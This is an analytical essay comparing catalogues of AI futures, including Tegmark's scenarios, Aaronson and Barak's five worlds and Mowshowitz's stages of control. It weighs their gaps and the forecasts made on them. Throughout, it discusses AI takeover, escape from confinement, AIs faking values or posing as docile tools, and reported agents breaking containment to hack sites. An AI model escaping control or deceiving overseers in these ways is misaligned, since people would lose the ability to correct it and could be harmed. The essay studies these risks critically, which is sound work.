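| Reversion | No | Yes | Yes | No | Open | Yes |
| Conquerors | Yes | No | – | – | – | Open |
| Descendants | Yes | No | – | – | – | Open |
| Self-destruction | No | No | – | – | – | No |

Six yes-or-no questions allow 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 combinations, but only 20 of them make sense. If humans exist, consciousness exists too, assuming that humans are conscious. That leaves superintelligence, control, safety and happiness to vary, which gives 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 combinations. If humans don't exist, the questions of whether they are in control, safe or happy don't apply. Only superintelligence and consciousness can vary, which gives four more combinations.

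To sort the scenarios into these 20 combinations, the next table reduces mixed answers to yes or no. The protector god counts as in control, because humans only feel that they are, and the humans under it count as safe and happy overall. Humans count as in control under a gatekeeper, because it overrules them on only one matter. The state in 1984 counts as human-led but unsafe, since it can "neutralise" anyone. Humans in the libertarian utopia and under the benevolent dictator count as happy because most seem to be. Scenarios with open answers appear more than once.

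| Humans are | With superintelligence | Without superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| In control, safe, happy | Enslaved god, gatekeeper | Egalitarian utopia |
| In control, safe, unhappy | Enslaved god, gatekeeper | *empty* |
| In control, unsafe, happy | Enslaved god, gatekeeper | 1984, reversion |
| In control, unsafe, unhappy | Enslaved god, gatekeeper | 1984, reversion |
| Not in control, safe, happy | Benevolent dictator, protector god | *empty* |
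| Not in control, safe, unhappy | Zookeeper | *empty* |
| Not in control, unsafe, happy | Libertarian utopia | *empty* |
| Not in control, unsafe, unhappy | *empty* | *empty* |
| Extinct, but something is conscious | Conquerors, descendants | *empty* |
| Extinct, and nothing is conscious | Conquerors, descendants | Self-destruction |

The twelve scenarios fill 13 combinations and leave seven empty. In one of the empty combinations, a superintelligence rules over humans who are neither safe nor happy. Tegmark's AIs may kill humans, neglect them or look after them, but none keeps them alive to make them suffer, which many people would consider the worst future of all.

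Four of the other gaps are worlds in which humans have lost control although no superintelligence exists. This might happen if large numbers of roughly human-level AIs ran companies and governments until nobody could do without them. Tegmark's catalogue has no such scenario, perhaps because he expects AIs at that level to improve themselves quickly. The 1984 scenario would fill two of these gaps if humans were counted as not in control there, which is defensible because nobody can change the rules.

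Another gap is a world without humans or superintelligence in which something is still conscious. Self-destruction would belong there if other animals survived, although Tegmark writes that it replaces humans with "nothing". Animal survival matters because Forethought estimates that another species would probably develop technology after us. The last gap is a world without superintelligence in which humans are in control and safe but unhappy. It could be a rich, peaceful and boring version of the present.

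The number of combinations the catalogue covers depends heavily on how one treats uncertain answers. Only the egalitarian utopia, zookeeper and self-destruction scenarios have a clear yes or no answer to every question that applies, and they cover three of the 20 combinations. If every mixed or open answer could count as either yes or no, the catalogue would cover 19.

Open answers are fairly easy to resolve by splitting the scenario. The enslaved god could become one scenario with kind rulers and another with cruel ones, each with a clear answer. Splitting doesn't help with mixed answers, because in the libertarian utopia some people thrive while others live in squalor. A better question would be how many people are happy. The question about control has a similar problem because it treats humans as a single group, so the answer for the enslaved god is "yes" even if one person gives all the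 orders.

The questions also leave out some important differences between scenarios. The gatekeeper and the enslaved god fill the same four combinations of answers, although the gatekeeper prevents progress and the enslaved god invents technology for its owners. The benevolent dictator and the protector god also share a combination, because none of the questions covers whether people know who rules them.

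### Why consciousness is a separate question

While discussing how to make the enslaved god scenario acceptable, Tegmark raises the possibility of a "zombie", an AI that is far more intelligent than any human but experiences nothing. If researchers learned which properties make a system conscious, governments could ban systems that have them. People could then use a superintelligence with a clear conscience, because it would feel no pain, frustration or boredom.

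Tegmark considers this a risky gamble. Making the AI unconscious removes one harm if humans keep control, but if a zombie AI escaped and killed everyone, he thinks the result might be the worst scenario imaginable, a universe without any experience in it. In his view, galaxies are beautiful only because somebody sees them, so even if a zombie civilisation built across the whole cosmos, it would all be "a huge and meaningless waste of space".

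The descendants scenario therefore covers two possible futures. If the robot children are conscious, love, curiosity and pleasure continue after the last human dies; otherwise, all of that ends with their parents. The parents couldn't tell which future they were in, because the robots would have superb social skills either way. Tegmark worries that the robots might fake their values. They might also appear conscious without being so, even if no one intended to deceive.

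*60+ Possible Futures* splits the conquerors scenario in the same way, into one entry where the AI turns humanity into paper clips without experiencing anything and another where it can enjoy the paper clips.

Asking whether consciousness exists is not enough to judge the value of a future. A universe full of conscious beings in agony would get a "yes", but most people would prefer an empty one. Tegmark's own example of the tortured upload, whose pain could exceed anything biologically possible, makes it hard to accept that an unconscious universe is the worst scenario imaginable. He separately asks readers whether they want to maximise positive experiences or minimise suffering, but none of the six questions covers this.

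The question also doesn't separate conscious machines from unconscious ones in the nine scenarios with living humans, which all get a "yes" because of the humans. The zookeeper scenario would get a "yes" even if the AI had no inner life and filled the galaxy with unconscious machinery, as long as it kept one enclosure of humans. In the enslaved god and egalitarian utopia scenarios, the moral problem is whether the machines are conscious, which the table's answer doesn't cover. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) asked readers of the book a more useful version of the question, which was whether they would want an AI helper to be conscious.

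### Three arrangements that may not last

The egalitarian utopia has a "yes" for everything people usually want, but Tegmark doubts it could survive. Brain doesn't explain why nobody in *Manna* has built a superintelligence, and the society keeps improving the technologies that could lead to one. Its citizens use Vertebrane, a network of brain implants that connects them to the world's information and can replace their sensory input. It can also disable the muscles of someone who is about to commit a crime. A large group called the Vites live almost entirely in virtual worlds while Vertebrane feeds and washes their bodies.

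From there, Tegmark sees a short path to superintelligence. The Vites regard their bodies as a distraction, and engineers are already working on ways to keep brains alive outside the body. Uploading would be the next step, and an uploaded mind could add computing power until it could redesign itself. Vertebrane might also become superintelligent. The Vites also seem uninterested in having physical children, so humanity could disappear even if none of this happened.

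Tegmark says in his summary that nobody in this society builds superintelligence because they lack incentives. That is hard to reconcile with Brain's defence of life without property. Brain argues that scientists and artists create out of curiosity, the urge to make things and the wish for their peers' admiration, so abolishing property would increase innovation. The same motives could lead somebody to build a superintelligence, and with free designs and free robots they would need no investor. Tegmark's remedy is to add a gatekeeper. Humans could then keep their utopia almost indefinitely, but they would no longer be in charge of everything and would have to get the gatekeeper's goal right the first time.

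The libertarian utopia requires several superintelligences to remain in balance for thousands of years. Tegmark asks why they wouldn't merge, or why the smartest wouldn't take over. The balance might never arise, since he thinks a rapid jump to superintelligence would probably produce a single world power. Cyborgs and uploads may not arise either, because most AI researchers expect superintelligence to be easier to build than an upload. The scenario therefore depends on slow progress and either an early breakthrough in uploading or AIs that choose to develop it for humans.

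It is also unclear why the AIs would respect the property of humans they have no use for. The inventor Ray Kurzweil suggests they would respect us for having created them. Tegmark replies that gratitude is a human emotion and we have no reason to expect it of AIs. He adds that even humans, who do feel gratitude, use birth control, which keeps the DNA that made them from being copied.

Defenders of the libertarian utopia could also argue that AIs might protect human property out of self-interest rather than gratitude. Weaker AIs have reason to fear stronger ones, so they might defend everyone's property to protect their own. This might work for a while, but the AIs could agree to protect only owners above a certain level of intelligence, which would be just as useful to them and would leave humans with nothing.

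Humans could lose their land even if the AIs always respected property rights. A superintelligence could persuade people to sell, or persuade the voters of a human-only zone to allow sales. Someone with a sick child might give up land for a cure. Tegmark adds that humans could also go extinct within a few thousand years, even with property rights intact and no conflict, because educated, entertained and busy people tend to have few children.

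The enslaved god scenario could also fail if rival groups each controlled a superintelligence. A group that thought its AI was stronger would be tempted to attack first. The weaker side would be tempted to loosen its AI's restraints, since losing the war might seem worse than risking a breakout. Tegmark therefore concentrates on a single confined AI, which he admits might still escape.

Even an AI that never escaped would keep offering its owners more powerful technology. Tegmark describes a race between the power of that technology and the wisdom with which people use it. If wisdom falls behind, people could destroy themselves. The rulers' goals could also become horrible over a few generations, even if they were good at first. A single leader can act efficiently but may become corrupt, and the succession is dangerous. Leadership that is too closed can't learn, but too much openness lets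 outsiders, including the AI, change its values. The Catholic Church is the only organisation that Tegmark credits with surviving for two thousand years, and critics fault it for changing both too much and too little. An institution would have to last five times as long to reach the chapter's 10,000 years, while controlling something much more intelligent than its members.

Tegmark also takes seriously the claim that a confined superintelligence might suffer. He compares the usual excuses for confining one with those of slave owners, who also said that their slaves felt less or were better off. But he warns against assuming that an AI has human feelings, since its designers might have made it enjoy its work. The computer scientist Jeff Hawkins expects the first superhuman machines to have no emotions, because machines without them would be simpler and cheaper to build. But Tegmark suggests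 that any highly intelligent system with a goal might develop preferences that give its existence value.

A kinder option is to let the AI spend most of its computing power on a virtual world of its own, as long as it does some work for humans. But the AI would then have a reason to want more computers, which it could get only outside its prison.

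## Two decision trees: Aaronson and Barak's five worlds and Mowshowitz's five outcomes

Tegmark describes twelve scenarios and then compares their properties, whereas Aaronson and Barak's April 2023 essay starts with three questions whose answers lead to one of five worlds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also uses a few questions to reach five outcomes, but he asks about control, which Aaronson and Barak leave out.

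### Five worlds from three questions

The table shows how the answers lead to the five worlds. Its last column gives the regulation that Aaronson and Barak think each world calls for.

| World | Does AI fizzle? | Does civilisation recognisably continue? | Is it good? | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Yes | – | – | Matters little |
| Futurama | No | Yes | Yes | Trials before mass release, defences against misuse |
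| AI-Dystopia | No | Yes | No | Antitrust and open-science rules to prevent it |
| Singularia | No | No | Yes | None, except perhaps to speed AI up |
| Paperclipalypse | No | No | No | A worldwide halt, enforced by armies |

In AI-Fizzle, progress in AI stalls fairly soon. AI replaces some jobs and raises productivity but falls short of 2023 expectations. Aaronson and Barak compare it to nuclear power, whose promise remains mostly unrealised after decades. The data and computation AI needs might rise so steeply with performance and reliability that humans, who use very little energy, remain the better choice for most jobs. Many people blame politics for the failure of nuclear power, and Aaronson and Barak leave open whether politics could also stall AI.

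Futurama and AI-Dystopia share their technical assumptions. AI does much of the work of human experts at a small fraction of the cost, proves hard theorems and passes the Turing test. It remains a tool, and most people feel no more inferior to it than to a car that outruns them. The change is as large as the Industrial Revolution. In Futurama, AI reduces poverty, and almost all the harm comes from human negligence or malice. In AI-Dystopia, the same technology extends surveillance, destroys jobs, enriches a tiny elite and frees rulers from depending on people who might refuse an order.

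In Singularia and Paperclipalypse, AI no longer needs human data, hardware or energy to improve. It does its own science and pursues goals in the physical world, like a new species that is to us what we were to *Homo erectus*. In Singularia the AIs treat humans as benevolent gods would, by design or by luck. Aaronson's *My Optimistic Vision for 2050* later described a similar world, in which a singleton AI aligned with human values meets everyone's material needs. People may do anything except harm each other, curtail each other's freedom or build an AI that could overthrow the singleton. Aaronson concedes that civilisation would no longer need humans to advance or defend it, but adds that it needs only a fraction of them for that now. He would accept such a future "in a heartbeat".

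In Paperclipalypse, the AIs oppose human existence or are indifferent to it, and humans go extinct, as the Neanderthals did. The AIs might pose as docile tools until they are ready to strike. In that case, people couldn't use the tree to tell which branch they were on, and would believe they lived in Futurama until the day they died.

### Opposite rules for different branches

For the Futurama scenario, Aaronson and Barak want regulators to treat AI somewhat like a new drug, which has complex effects and needs trials before mass release. They would put more effort into thwarting bad actors than into keeping AI from them, for example by using AI to find security holes and detect misinformation. Their model is cryptography, which most democracies let ordinary citizens use because restricting it would do more harm than it would prevent.

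Aaronson and Barak suggest concentrating on the other worlds "for methodological reasons alone", however likely one considers extinction, because ordinary regulation achieves so little in Paperclipalypse. A commenter named Bruno objected that even a few years' delay would be a gigantic win, as it would be for a patient with a terminal illness.

Another commenter, Jisk, made the more serious objection that antitrust and open-science rules keep several developers close together in capability, which gives each a reason to rush ahead with minimal safety checks. So if superintelligence is coming, the rules that protect people from AI-Dystopia could help to kill them. Aaronson agreed that different beliefs about AI can justify opposite rules. Since experts didn't agree on which worlds were plausible, he wanted regulation to move slowly while people learned more and tried to avoid immediate harms.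 Barak expected politicians to care mainly about competitiveness and jobs, whatever anyone recommended.

Jisk's argument undermines the advice to set Paperclipalypse aside, because a government that plans only for the milder worlds may adopt rules that make Paperclipalypse more likely.

### What Impagliazzo's worlds had that these lack

The essay takes its format from Russell Impagliazzo's five worlds: Algorithmica, Heuristica, Pessiland, Minicrypt and Cryptomania. These correspond to possible answers to the P versus NP problem and the main open questions in cryptography. The P versus NP problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In Algorithmica it can, and most cryptography fails. In Cryptomania, people who have never met can exchange messages securely.

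A proof could permanently rule out one of Impagliazzo's worlds but not AI-Dystopia, because Aaronson and Barak's worlds depend on human discoveries, laws and social choices as well as on mathematics. The commenter Nick Drozd suggested pairing each world in one set with each in the other and asking which of the 25 combinations are possible. For instance, if some puzzles are too hard even for a superintelligence, that might limit how far it could transform civilisation. The exercise could narrow the answers to the first two questions in the tree, but it wouldn't help determine whether the result is good.

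Some of the five worlds may also be temporary. A commenter named jonathan argued that if the current approach to AI fizzled, researchers would try others and eventually succeed, unless people decided to stop. He therefore saw low, medium and high capability as phases that humanity passes through, with good and bad versions of the last two. On this view, AI-Fizzle and Futurama are transitions, and only the high-capability worlds are end states.

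### Worlds between the branches

John Preskill's question about cyborgs was one of many about missing worlds. Malcolm S plotted the five worlds by how much change each involves and how good that change is. He found none in which the change is very large but neither clearly good nor clearly bad, an outcome he considered likely. Aaronson replied that he and Barak had allowed for a future that some people would call Futurama and others AI-Dystopia. Malcolm S pointed out that this covers only moderate change.

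In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk from February 2024, Aaronson imagined AI that surpasses us as far as we surpass chimpanzees but never treats us as we have treated them. This AI changes human life about as much as the last 20,000 years did, and people may disagree about whether the change is wonderful or terrible. He then showed the audience the same five-world tree, which has no obvious place for this future.

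A commenter named Christopher proposed "Suffocalypse", in which an AI cares enough about humans to keep them alive but not enough about what they want. It might drug them in tiny cages or make them fight in a boxing ring forever. Tegmark's catalogue has a similar gap, since it includes no scenario in which a superintelligence keeps humans alive in misery. By the tree's questions, Suffocalypse falls under Paperclipalypse because civilisation has ended badly, but the description of Paperclipalypse requires extinction. The questions and the descriptions therefore define different sets of futures.

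Daniel Paleka complained that sorting worlds by outcome hides how close they can be, since two worlds that differ in one decision by one person could end up under different names. Aaronson told another commenter that the worlds are points on a continuum, where an extreme enough Futurama is effectively Singularia and an extreme enough AI-Dystopia is effectively Paperclipalypse.

Paleka went too far in concluding that the classification offers nothing anyone could act on. People can partly observe in advance whether AI will remain a tool, and the answer affects which rules make sense. His complaint applies much better to the last question, whether things go well. Regulation is supposed to influence the answer, so nobody can take it as given when choosing the regulation. The advice that Singularia needs no rules rests on this mistake, because the right rules may be what gets humanity there.

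Isaac Grosof rejected the tree's standard for separating good outcomes from bad. He felt no special tie to his own species and cared about whether any beings have interesting, joyful lives. On his definition, a civilisation of flourishing AIs that had replaced humanity would be Singularia, and Paperclipalypse would be a future in which nothing joyful ever happens again. Applying his definition requires knowing whether the AIs experience anything, and the parents in Tegmark's descendants scenario face the same uncertainty.

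### Does extinction require a strange goal?

The name Paperclipalypse comes from the AI that wants only paper clips, and the essay describes a strong but "weirdly-specific goal" as the usual way to imagine the scenario. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who advocates a worldwide halt to AI development, objected in the comments that an AI could cause human extinction without such a goal. In his example, an AI has thousands of desires, of which 90% are easy to satisfy and the rest use up all the nearby galaxies. Humans would then die unless the best arrangement the AI could reach happened to include them. Yudkowsky uses paper clips to stand for any result that we would find worthless even on the broadest view of value.

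Barak replied that the essay had called the strange goal a common depiction, not the only route. He doubted that an AI would have any strong goals, meaning goals that imply using up galaxies, and he thought that a thousand of them were much the same as one. He argued that most humans would recoil from a goal that required all the Earth's resources, and that they have come to care more about preserving other species. An intelligent AI would also know that it couldn't predict the distant future, so it would keep things that might prove useful, much as Harvard manages its endowment carefully because it intends to last for centuries.

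A commenter named Paul answered that an AI could preserve its options with a small zoo or a bank of human DNA. Free humans might build a rival, so caution could lead the AI to lock them up. This is a good reply to the argument from uncertainty, because that argument supports keeping the ability to produce humans but not their civilisation.

Yudkowsky's argument also has a weak point. He treats an AI's goals as accidents of training, and accidents would rarely produce a wish for happy humans. Aaronson doubted that this reasoning applies. He noted that in complexity theory, a randomly chosen function has properties that almost none of the functions people care about have. AIs that humans build, or that evolve from those AIs, might be just as far from a random sample. He concluded only that nobody knows whether they would be safe. The disagreement is therefore about how AIs acquire their goals,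 and counting the possible goals does little to resolve it.

### Asking first who is in control

Mowshowitz, in *Stages of Survival*, first asks whether the world permanently lacks AGI. If it does, he calls the outcome the Dune solution, after the science-fiction novels in which humanity has outlawed thinking machines. If AGI exists, he asks whether humans or AGIs are in control and whether the result is a catastrophe, which gives four more outcomes: human control, human-induced catastrophe, aligned AGIs in control, and AGI-induced catastrophe.

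In Aaronson and Barak's tree, AI is a tool if civilisation recognisably continues and an independent agent if it doesn't. Because they never ask who is in control, a superintelligence that humans control, like Tegmark's enslaved god, doesn't fit naturally into their tree. Mowshowitz has two outcomes for such a system, depending on what its owners do. But he doesn't ask how much the world changes, so human control could cover both a slightly richer version of today and a civilisation spread across the galaxy.

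The order of the questions matters too, because the later questions don't apply to a future that has already left the tree. Neither tree has a question about whether a world without powerful AI is good. AI-Fizzle therefore includes both prosperous and miserable worlds, and the Dune solution includes both a wise agreement and a tyranny like Tegmark's 1984. If Aaronson and Barak had first asked whether things go well, AI-Fizzle would have split in two. Mowshowitz does mention that people disagree about whether never building AGI would itself be a catastrophe.

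He thinks disagreement about how to classify outcomes is an underrated reason why people give different probabilities of doom. Two people might both expect AGIs to replace humanity gradually and peacefully, but if one calls this a catastrophe and the other a success, their estimates of doom could be far apart.

### Which outcomes could last?

Zvi adds eight stages to his five outcomes, lettered from a to h:

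- **a:** No existing model could become an AGI without a new training run.
- **b:** One could, with the right software built around it, but nobody knows how.
- **c:** People know how but haven't done it.
- **d:** AGI exists, and humans control all of it that matters.
- **e:** Some capable AGIs are outside human control.
- **f:** Most are outside human control, but humans still control the future.
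- **g:** AGIs control the future.
- **h:** They also expand aggressively through space.

For stages b to g, Mowshowitz also distinguishes between one model or AGI group, a few, and many. By default, the world moves towards later stages and wider access. He then asks at which stages it could stop without a catastrophe.

He finds stage f implausible, if not contradictory, because he sees no reason why AGIs that nobody controls would leave the future to humans. Stage d is hard to maintain if many people have their own AGI, since somebody will choose to set one free. People had already tried to "free" Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot. A law against releasing AGIs wouldn't be enough, so almost everyone would have to be unable to release one. If some AGIs did escape, humans might limit them to a fixed share of resources through taxes and other restrictions, but this would require very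 strong international coordination and intrusive government.

He thinks a world in which one or a few groups hold all the AGIs is more stable, provided those groups know how to control them. He also sees promise in stopping at stage a, where governments could target the training of new models. At stage g, humans would depend on AGIs continuing to care about them through rapid change and competition, or on some other reason for the AGIs not to take their resources.

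Aaronson and Barak say that humanity could move from one of their worlds to another but don't describe how. Mowshowitz's stages show how such changes could happen. Each way of spreading access or loosening control is a step towards a different outcome, and some steps may be irreversible. He argues that solving alignment, the problem of giving AGIs goals compatible with ours, is necessary but not sufficient, because competition would still push people to give up control.

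One of Mowshowitz's readers objected that AGI might not be very powerful. Perhaps it would take half a data centre to run the equivalent of one Einstein, and self-improvement would only double that output. Such a world would look much like ours, and the reader thought it would fit none of the five outcomes clearly. Human control seems the closest fit, but the phrase means little if the AGIs are no more dangerous than clever employees. Aaronson and Barak's tree handles this case better because it includes the question of how much AI changes.

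Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, raises a problem for Zvi's first question. Cowen accepts that AI can be very powerful but doubts that AGI is a well-defined concept, and he sees a continuum rather than the threshold others see. If he is right, people could disagree for years about whether the world had left the Dune solution. Zvi allows that humans might lose control to systems short of AGI, the possibility missing from Tegmark's catalogue.

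### Forecasts without a referee

The combined estimate of the 245 forecasters on Metaculus has varied only slightly. At another point, Metaculus showed 30.6% for Futurama, 24.4% for AI-Dystopia and 19% for Singularia. An earlier set of estimates, from 230 people, covers all five worlds.

Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has two markets on the same worlds. The site's moderators will decide the answer to *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* in 2150. The creator of *Which AI future will we get?* will decide that market's answer. The table shows the second market at two times.

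| World | Metaculus, 230 forecasters | Manifold, moderators decide | Manifold, author decides, 55 traders | Manifold, author decides, 69 traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 0.7% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 38% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 18% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% | 34% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 9% | 30% |

The estimate for Paperclipalypse in the author's market was 9% at one time and 30% at another, so a few traders can evidently change it a lot. Traders also have little reason to bet on human extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings.

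Metaculus and Manifold differ most on whether things go well, based on the probabilities for each branch of the tree, calculated from the first two columns. The chance of AI-Fizzle is about one in ten on both sites. If AI doesn't fizzle, the chance that civilisation recognisably continues is 59% on Metaculus and 50% on Manifold. If civilisation does recognisably continue, the chance of a good result is 52% on Metaculus and 80% on Manifold. If it doesn't, the figures are 55% and 84%. The Manifold traders may expect better events, or they may have a lower standard for "good".

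Someone has to decide which world came about before any of these forecasts can be scored. In the comments under the original essay, a reader from Metaculus proposed that Aaronson, Barak and the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz vote on it. Aaronson declined, and Barak remarked that if civilisation didn't continue in a recognisable form, Metaculus probably wouldn't either. The second Manifold market's creator plans to use the market's own probabilities as a guide when resolving it, but reserves the right to deviate from them. This gives traders a reason to predict what other traders will do instead of which world will come about.

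Barak suggested a more objective test, the growth of world economic output. Slow growth would indicate AI-Fizzle, growth like that of earlier revolutions would indicate Futurama or AI-Dystopia, and much faster growth would indicate Singularia or Paperclipalypse. This might settle the first two questions in the tree if people agreed on the thresholds. It can't distinguish Futurama from AI-Dystopia, since output could grow quickly while a tiny elite took nearly all of it.

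The baseline is also unclear. When a commenter asked which world we live in now, Aaronson answered that the present is by definition closest to AI-Fizzle, because the categories describe how a future would differ from today. A judge in 2050 who had grown up with advanced AI might see little remarkable in a world that would have astonished the essay's first readers. On Manifold, one trader asked whether a world war that stopped AI development would count as AI-Fizzle, and another asked what would happen with several gods, only some of them benevolent. Forecasters could probably agree on whether humans were extinct, but without an agreed standard for a good society, they probably couldn't agree on whether either of the two worlds rated most likely on Metaculus had come about.

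### Has AI fizzled?

Aaronson explained in the comments why he had included AI-Fizzle, although some of his friends thought it too unlikely to mention. Developers were already training AI on most of the public internet, and a shortage of new data might stop progress. Without a new approach, AI might then only recombine ideas it had already seen and never make revolutionary discoveries. But GPT-4 seemed to get more understanding than GPT-3 out of the same data by using more computation, and nobody knew how far that could continue.

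In his 2024 talk, Aaronson gave a more testable version of the scenario. Language models would keep improving on GPT-4 without ever seeming qualitatively different, and nobody would turn them into stable autonomous agents that pursue goals in the real world.

This version has held up poorly. Willison (2025) quotes Aaronson's account of using GPT-5 on a proof about quantum complexity classes, his speciality. The model made mistakes, and Aaronson corrected it over several rounds, as he might with a graduate student. He thought it almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper but could help an expert who was stuck.

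A later post in his blog's *Archive for the ‘The Fate of Humanity’ Category* goes much further. Aaronson writes that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it was time to panic when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and when AIs solved major mathematical problems. He now thinks both have happened. Agents that can do this are more than better versions of GPT-4, and his worry that AI could only recombine old ideas looks much weaker.

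Dramatic feats are still a poor guide to how useful AI is in ordinary work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes AI as becoming a bit more useful every month for years, while opinion swung back and forth. Many experts were sceptical of short timelines in 2025, then in early 2026 suddenly predicted an imminent explosion in AI's intelligence. The steady improvement matters more than the change in opinion, and it is hard to reconcile with a scenario in which AI progress stalls fairly soon after April 2023.

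The economic half of the definition remains undecided. AI could solve research problems and still be too expensive or unreliable for most jobs. Soft Machines' *The economic impact of AI* reports that American productivity growth has risen significantly since 2023. Some of the rise comes from oil and gas and some from the technology sector itself, but productivity has also grown in service industries that use technology. The essay says it is plausible that AI is responsible for part of this, but that doesn't show that AI is transforming the economy.

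Better data might not settle the matter, because the boundary between AI-Fizzle and Futurama has moved. In the 2023 essay, Aaronson and Barak classed a change on the scale of the information revolution as Futurama. A year later, Aaronson said that language models might be as transformative as the internet even if progress fizzled. An economy that AI had changed as much as the internet did could therefore count as Futurama in the essay but as AI-Fizzle in Aaronson's later account. The technical case for expecting a fizzle has weakened considerably, but one could still have political causes, such as a treaty or a war that stopped AI long before it reached its limits.

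## Long lists and maps of AI futures

Aaronson and Barak's readers kept proposing futures that didn't fit any of the five worlds. Longer lists can include such futures; *60+ Possible Futures*, for example, has grown to 73 entries in eight categories.

| Category | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI, because humanity prevents it | 10 | Catastrophic risk tax: economists price the danger of AGI research so highly that nobody can afford to do it |
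| No AGI, because humanity dies out in another way | 3 | Destruction by nature: a meteor or supervolcano |
| No AGI, because humanity takes a different path | 4 | Unnecessity: people flourish without AGI and see no point in building it |
| No AGI, for other reasons | 5 | Lack of resources: AGI would need too much energy |
| AGI exists, and humans die | 8 | Earth Loving AI: the AI wipes out humanity for the sake of other life |
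| AGI exists, and human life is fairly normal | 23 | Democratic AI: the AI proposes policies and carries out only those that win a majority vote |
| AGI exists, and humans are very different | 11 | Hivemind AI: people link their brains into one superintelligence |
| AGI exists, and the universe gets optimised | 9 | Pareto Optimal AI: the AI acts only if every human likes the result at least as much as inaction |

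The author requires each entry to have at least a 0.01% chance, which is a very low threshold. If every entry only just met it, all 73 together would have a probability of 0.73%. One entry, "Bizarre coincidences", may not meet it. In that scenario, AGI kills everyone in almost all timelines of a multiverse, and people in the few remaining timelines see increasingly strange accidents stop anyone from building it. If fewer than one in 10,000 timelines remain, the entry falls below the threshold, unless one counts only timelines where people are still alive.

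Several entries describe possibilities that the shorter catalogues lack. In "Once-but-never-again AI", a powerful AI short of superintelligence causes a catastrophe, the survivors turn it off, and humanity makes sure nobody develops such AI again. This scenario matters for policy because a ban that looks hopeless today might be easy to agree on after a disaster. In "Suicidal AI", people build aligned AGI several times, but whenever it passes a certain level of intelligence, the chips melt and the source code disappears. In "Torturing AI" and "Enslaving AI", an AI keeps humans alive in misery, which may be the worst possibility missing from Tegmark's catalogue.

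The list is more useful for choosing futures to aim for than for assigning probabilities. One commenter rated "Personal Assistant AI" close to 100% certain and four other entries "borderline certain". All five ratings could be right, since a world could have AI assistants, uploaded minds and brain implants at once, but they can't be probabilities of mutually exclusive futures. Another commenter preferred to think of the real future as a hybrid of many entries, which is realistic but makes a forecast based on the list very hard to score.

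The category names don't summarise the entries well. The "somewhat normal" futures include one where an AI keeps a few humans in a kind of zoo and another where a small group of AI developers rules the world.

### Twelve endgames from best to worst

*Ranking the endgames of AI development* sorts possible futures into twelve broad categories and ranks them by how good they are. Its author once believed that humanity would either align AGI and live happily ever after or fail and die, but decided that this left out too much. The author arrived at the categories by listing other possible futures, then turning the assumptions behind them into a tree of eleven yes-or-no questions to check for gaps. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) here means AI that no human can reliably beat at any useful task a computer can do.

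| Rank | Endgame | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ASI Eutopia | A few firms run an aligned ASI, society chooses its values, and animals and possibly AIs count too |
| 2 | Decentralised ASI | Many groups, or even everyone, control an ASI |
| 3 | No ASI | Humanity can't build ASI or chooses not to |
| 4 | Semi-Aligned ASI | As in 1, but only humans benefit |
| 5 | ASI Aligned to Creators | The ASI serves the company or government that built it |
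| 6 | Misaligned AI without Takeover | The AI has the wrong goals but doesn't seize control |
| 7 | AI Takeover with positive externalities | AI rules, and humans do well |
| 8 | AI Tyranny | AI rules, and humans live in worse conditions than today |
| 9 | Major Catastrophe | A disaster sets technology back by at least a century |
| 10 | Everyone dies | AI kills more than 99.9% of people |
| 11 | S-Risk | AI keeps humans in a world where they would prefer to die |
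| 12 | Hyper risk | AI deliberately maximises human suffering |

The ranking reflects the author's personal preferences. The author is largely utilitarian and compares worlds by estimating the average person's quality of life. The worlds are set 100 to 200 years or more in the future. By then, the author expects science to have slowed and a ruling superintelligence with stable values to keep conditions fairly constant.

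This order depends on more than average quality of life. An empty world has no average person, so ranking extinction above S-Risk requires a separate judgement that some lives are worse than no life. Semi-Aligned ASI ranks fourth because many of its worlds still have factory farms. But factory farms already exist without ASI, so this doesn't explain why No ASI ranks higher. The order would make more sense if ASI were likely to expand factory farming or make it permanent.

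Most of the tree's questions have precise definitions, and some of the definitions have odd results. "Everyone dies" could leave about eight million people alive, although the author expects the population to keep falling in most such worlds. A world has positive value if more than half of its people would prefer being alive to being dead, so an AI Tyranny could have positive value even if almost half its people wished they were dead.

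One commenter thought the story *Friendship is Optimal* belonged under the seventh endgame but could also fit the eighth, tenth or eleventh. The author replied that people living in the seventh, eighth or eleventh would probably find it very hard to tell which one they were in because of all the misinformation. The commenter also pointed out that a major catastrophe is an event, and that humanity might recover from it and reach one of the other endgames. The author agreed that this category was an outlier and said the endgames need only last some centuries.

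### A map of control and wellbeing

GLOBAÏA's interactive web page *How It Could Go* plots 26 ways humans and AI might coexist, from "egalitarian utopia" to "cosmic coalition", by how much control humans keep (horizontal axis) and how well they fare (vertical axis). Readers can add eight routes to an AI takeover, for a total of 34 points. Unlike a single ranking, the two axes can show that people might be happy without being in charge. On such a map, Tegmark's benevolent dictator would have high wellbeing and little human control.

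The positions appear to be GLOBAÏA's own judgement. The notes to *Faster Than Oversight*, GLOBAÏA's online observatory that includes the map, describe the scenarios as its synthesis of the expert literature but don't explain how they were scored for control or wellbeing. GLOBAÏA is much stricter with its chart of experts' estimates of catastrophe. It plots only figures that people stated and has removed those it couldn't trace.

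A dot also suggests more precision than a scenario can have. In Tegmark's "enslaved god" scenario, wellbeing could be very high or very low depending on who owns the AI, so a vertical line would represent the scenario better.

GLOBAÏA concludes from the map that "most scenarios involve surrendering control". This describes only the scenarios GLOBAÏA selected, and that selection might favour loss of control for several reasons. One is that the map covers coexistence with AI, so it omits the 19 futures in the 73-entry list in which humanity survives without AGI. Adding them would put many more points on the side where humans keep control.

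Fiction probably influences these scenarios too. GLOBAÏA links each scenario to a story it echoes and opens the observatory with fifteen myths about beings who create forces they can't control. Avin's complaint that fiction favours extremes applies here, since it is hard to write an exciting story in which the engineers stay in charge and everything works.

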